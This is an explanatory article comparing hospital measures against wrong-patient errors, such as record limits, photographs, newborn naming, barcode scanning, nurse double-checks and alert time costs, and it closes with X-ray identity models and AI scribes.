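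Limiting clinicians to one patient record at a time made no detectable difference to the rate of wrong-patient orders. Over about 4.5 million ordering sessions, clinicians with the limit had 90.7 wrong-patient sessions per 100,000, compared with 88.0 for those without it.

The result is weaker than the trial's size suggests, because clinicians who were allowed to open four records had only one open in 66.2% of their sessions. The limit could therefore have affected at most about a third of sessions. If having several records open raised the error rate by 30% in those sessions, the overall rate would be only about 10% higher, which is just within the trial's margin of error. The emergency departments offer a better test, because clinicians there had more than one record open in about two-thirds of sessions. Error rates there were also almost the same with and without the limit, though the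 margin of error was wider. *Limiting the number of open charts does not impact wrong patient order* (2020) reached the same conclusion in 13 other emergency departments.

Weatherford and colleagues report that some doctors got around the limit by using a colleague's login or giving orders aloud. The revised federal guidance no longer recommends the limit.

### Photographs in the record

A doctor who has met the patient may notice the wrong face in a photograph at the top of the record, without having to click or type anything. In July 2018 an emergency department in Boston began a campaign to photograph patients as they registered. Salmasian and colleagues compared about 2.56 million orders, placed over two years, for patients with and without photographs.

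Patients with a photograph had 133 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 orders, 28% fewer than the 186 for patients without one. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, the odds of an event were 43% lower with a photograph.

The study didn't randomise patients, and staff photographed a smaller share of the sickest ones. That probably didn't create the apparent benefit, since doctors made fewer wrong-patient errors with the sickest patients, whom they may watch more closely. But patients who agreed to a photograph could have differed in ways the researchers didn't record.

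Salmasian and colleagues also argue that errors fell as the number of photographs rose, which would support a causal link, but the fall was smaller than the difference between the groups would predict. During the campaign, the share of orders with a photograph rose by about 2.2 percentage points a month. If a photograph lowered the rate from 186 to 133 events per 100,000 orders, the overall rate should have fallen by about 1.1 a month. The reported fall was 0.19. Either something other than the photographs explains much of the difference between the groups, or the published figure is in the wrong units.

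Other studies also suggest that patient photographs help. In a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of an event when the record had a photograph. Weatherford and colleagues cite a simulation in which people who were in the wrong record noticed sooner if it had a photograph. A randomised trial would give better evidence, and Montefiore Einstein has registered one at several academic medical centres.

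A photograph helps less when the doctor hasn't met the patient, or when two patients look alike. Newborns present both problems and often share a name as well.

### Names that tell newborns apart

A newborn needs an identification wristband at once, often before the parents have chosen a name, so many hospitals used temporary first names such as "Babyboy" and "Babygirl". Several babies in a neonatal intensive care unit could then have the same first name, similar surnames and nearly the same date of birth.

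Adelman and others studied the effect of identifying newborns by the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl", at the Montefiore hospitals in New York. Twins also got a number, as in "1Judysboy" and "2Judysboy". These changes meant that fewer babies shared a name. According to Fox News, retract-and-reorder events fell 36%, from 59.5 to 37.9 per 100,000 orders. That reduction is nearly as large as the one from re-entering identifiers, but doctors had no extra step.

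The evidence is less certain than a trial's because the researchers compared one year with the next, so anything else that changed in the unit could have contributed to the reduction. The rates correspond to only about 94 events under the old names and 54 under the new ones, and the confidence interval runs from a 3% to a 58% reduction in the odds.

The new names could also make it easier to confuse a baby with its mother, because they are more like the mother's name. Weatherford and colleagues mention a doctor who ordered psychiatric drugs for a newborn after mistaking "MC [male child] Jane Doe" for the baby's mother. Still, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required distinctive names for newborns since January 2019, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*.

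### Scanning the wristband

A drug ordered in the right record can still reach the wrong patient if a nurse takes it to the wrong bed. Many hospitals print a barcode on each patient's wristband and another on each dose. The nurse scans both, and the software compares them with the patient's orders. This check can tell the right patient from the wrong one if the wristband is on the patient, because a nurse at the wrong bed scans the wrong patient's code.

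In 2010, Eric Poon and colleagues published a study of a Boston hospital that was introducing scanning, in which observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses. Excluding timing errors, nurses made errors in 11.5% of doses on wards without scanning and 6.8% on wards with it. Errors that could have harmed the patient fell from 3.1% of doses to 1.6%. These figures cover every other kind of error, including wrong drugs and wrong doses, and the hospital didn't assign wards to scanning at random. Putting a blood sample in a tube with another patient's label is a mistake closer to entering an order for the wrong patient. Weatherford and colleagues cite an analysis in which this mistake was less than a third as common at hospitals that identified patients electronically.

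The protection from scanning depends on where the patient's barcode is. In 2008, Ross Koppel and colleagues described 15 ways nurses worked around scanning at several hospitals. Some attached copies of patients' barcodes to carts, door frames or their own belts. Others scanned the drugs for several patients in advance and carried them all on one cart. A copy on a door frame scans successfully whoever is in the bed, so the software records the patient's identity as confirmed when nobody has checked it.

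Nurses usually had practical reasons for working around the scanner. Koppel and colleagues listed 31 causes, including torn or soaked wristbands, flat batteries and poor wireless connections. If a scanner often fails on the right patient, a nurse learns to blame the equipment, so a failed scan no longer stops her when she has the wrong patient.

Scanning a palm or fingerprint would prevent the copying, because the patient has to be there. The revised guidance recommends such scans before certain procedures, but some privacy laws restrict them.

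A barcode scan at the bedside checks that the nurse has reached the patient named in the order, so it cannot catch an order that the doctor entered for the wrong patient. If she orders Mr Hill's antibiotic in Mr Hall's record, the computer lists the drug as Mr Hall's. The nurse takes it to Mr Hall, his wristband matches the order, and the scan passes.

### A second nurse who has already heard the answer

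Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them. In an independent check, each nurse works out the patient and dose alone before they compare results. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other something that could influence her. If the first nurse says "This is Mrs Lee's 5 milligrams, can you sign?", the second is likely to look for Mrs Lee's name and the number five. If she reads the wristband and the order herself before hearing the name or dose, she can reach a different answer.

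Nurses at one children's hospital almost never did independent checks. Observers there followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*). Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses.

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
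| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Where policy required a double-check, nurses made about as many errors when they did one (72 per 100 doses) as when they didn't (71), according to Patient Safety Solutions' *More Caution on Double Checks* (2020). These errors were of every kind, and few would have involved the wrong patient. The study also can't show whether independent checks work better than primed ones, because nurses did so few independent checks.

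One of its findings is some evidence in favour of primed checks. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower, even though only 1.7% of those checks were independent. A nurse who asks for help because something looks odd may get more attention from a colleague than one who needs a signature. The nurses who chose extra checks may also have been more careful in the first place.

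A randomised simulation from 2018, which Patient Safety Solutions also describes, gives a better idea of what a second person can add. The researchers planted errors and had emergency nurses prepare drugs for a simulated patient, either alone or with a second nurse.

| Planted error | Noticed with a single check | Noticed with a double-check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose for the patient's weight | 9% | 33% |
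| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |

Even with two nurses checking, two-thirds missed the wrong dose. In some cases the first nurse had doubts and the second talked her out of them. The second nurses who did this tended to be older and more experienced, so the first nurse may have deferred to their authority. The study didn't include a wrong patient. In a more recent simulation that did, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, 60% of the staff noticed that the name on the wristband didn't match the record.

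*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found too little evidence to say whether double-checks reduce errors. Only three of the studies it covered reported whether and how they had separated independent checks from primed ones. The others may have averaged a useful check with one in which the second nurse mostly repeats the first nurse's opinion.

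Telling nurses to check more independently may not be enough. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or shortened checks because they were interrupted, had heavy workloads or had no second nurse available. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague. The review recommends requiring independent checks only where the risk is higher, and providing enough staff to do them.

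According to Patient Safety Solutions, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American charity, suggests that a barcode may be more reliable than a second nurse for confirming the patient and drug, but that the nurse may be better at spotting a wrongly programmed pump or a tube connected to the wrong line.

### Seconds per order

A check that takes a few seconds can use a lot of doctors' time, because they repeat it more than a thousand times for each error it prevents. In five New York emergency departments, Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, 2015) tested an alert that doctors couldn't close for 2.5 seconds. Doctors spent an average of 4.2 seconds on it, and wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

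Preventing one event took 1.5 hours of doctors' time, or about 43 shifts for one doctor at 2.1 minutes per shift. The measure counts only errors that doctors catch within minutes, so most of that time went on preventing near misses. If errors that reach a patient are 100 times rarer and fall by the same proportion, preventing one takes about 150 hours.

Re-entering identifiers added 6.6 seconds per session in Adelman's trial, or about 183 hours for every 100,000 sessions, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*. The table combines this added time with error rates from the later trial on open records, for clinicians who could have four records open. It assumes that re-entry would cut errors by 40% in every setting.

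| Setting | Wrong-patient sessions per 100,000 | Prevented by re-entry | Clinician time per event prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital wards | 185.1 | 74 | 2.5 hours |
| Emergency departments | 161.3 | 65 | 2.8 hours |
| Outpatient clinics | 8.2 | 3 | 56 hours |

The same check costs about 20 times as much per prevented event in outpatient clinics as in emergency departments, so a hospital could reasonably require it only in emergency departments.

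Frequent checks also lose some of their effect through alert fatigue, in which people stop reading alerts that are nearly always unnecessary. Across the whole 2019 trial, only about one session in 1,100 contained a detected wrong-patient order, so an alert at the start of every session would almost always be irrelevant, and doctors would have good reason to expect that. In Green's study, the reduction in errors had shrunk from 30% to 24.8% after two years. Most of the benefit lasted, perhaps because the forced delay left doctors with little to do but look at the name.

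Double-checks by nurses take even longer, at 6.4 minutes each in Westbrook's study, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Photographs are cheap by comparison. The Boston hospital spent less than $1,600 on equipment and expected to spend about $1,000 a year maintaining it, but it also had to train staff and supervise the work.

### Recognising a body instead of a name

X-rays can also end up in the wrong patient's record, and an image model can look for these errors without relying on the name. In 2022, Kai Packhäuser and colleagues trained a model to decide whether two chest X-rays came from the same person. It was right about 95.6% of the time, even though patients' bodies had changed between X-rays. The researchers were concerned about privacy, because such a model could reveal whose X-ray is in an anonymous collection. But a hospital could also use one to compare each new X-ray with earlier ones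 under the same name.

This would be a more independent check than rereading the label, because the shape of a patient's ribs doesn't depend on what somebody typed. The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose one X-ray in 1,000 is in the wrong record, and a model flags 95% of those and 5% of the correctly filed ones. Out of 100,000 X-rays, it would catch 95 of the 100 misfiled ones but also flag 4,995 correctly filed ones. Only about one alarm in 54 would be real, and staff would soon develop alert fatigue. For half the alarms to be real, the model could wrongly flag only about one correctly filed X-ray in 1,000. The check also needs an earlier X-ray of the same patient, so it can't help on a first visit.

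AI can also introduce wrong-patient errors. Suppose a program listens to a consultation and drafts the orders in whichever record is open. If the doctor has left the previous patient's record on the screen, the drafts will go there, and they will look right to her because they match the conversation she has just had. The program could catch the mistake by comparing the conversation with the record, for example if the patient mentions being pregnant and the record belongs to a man of 70. This check would be less likely to catch a mix-up between two pregnant women of the same age.
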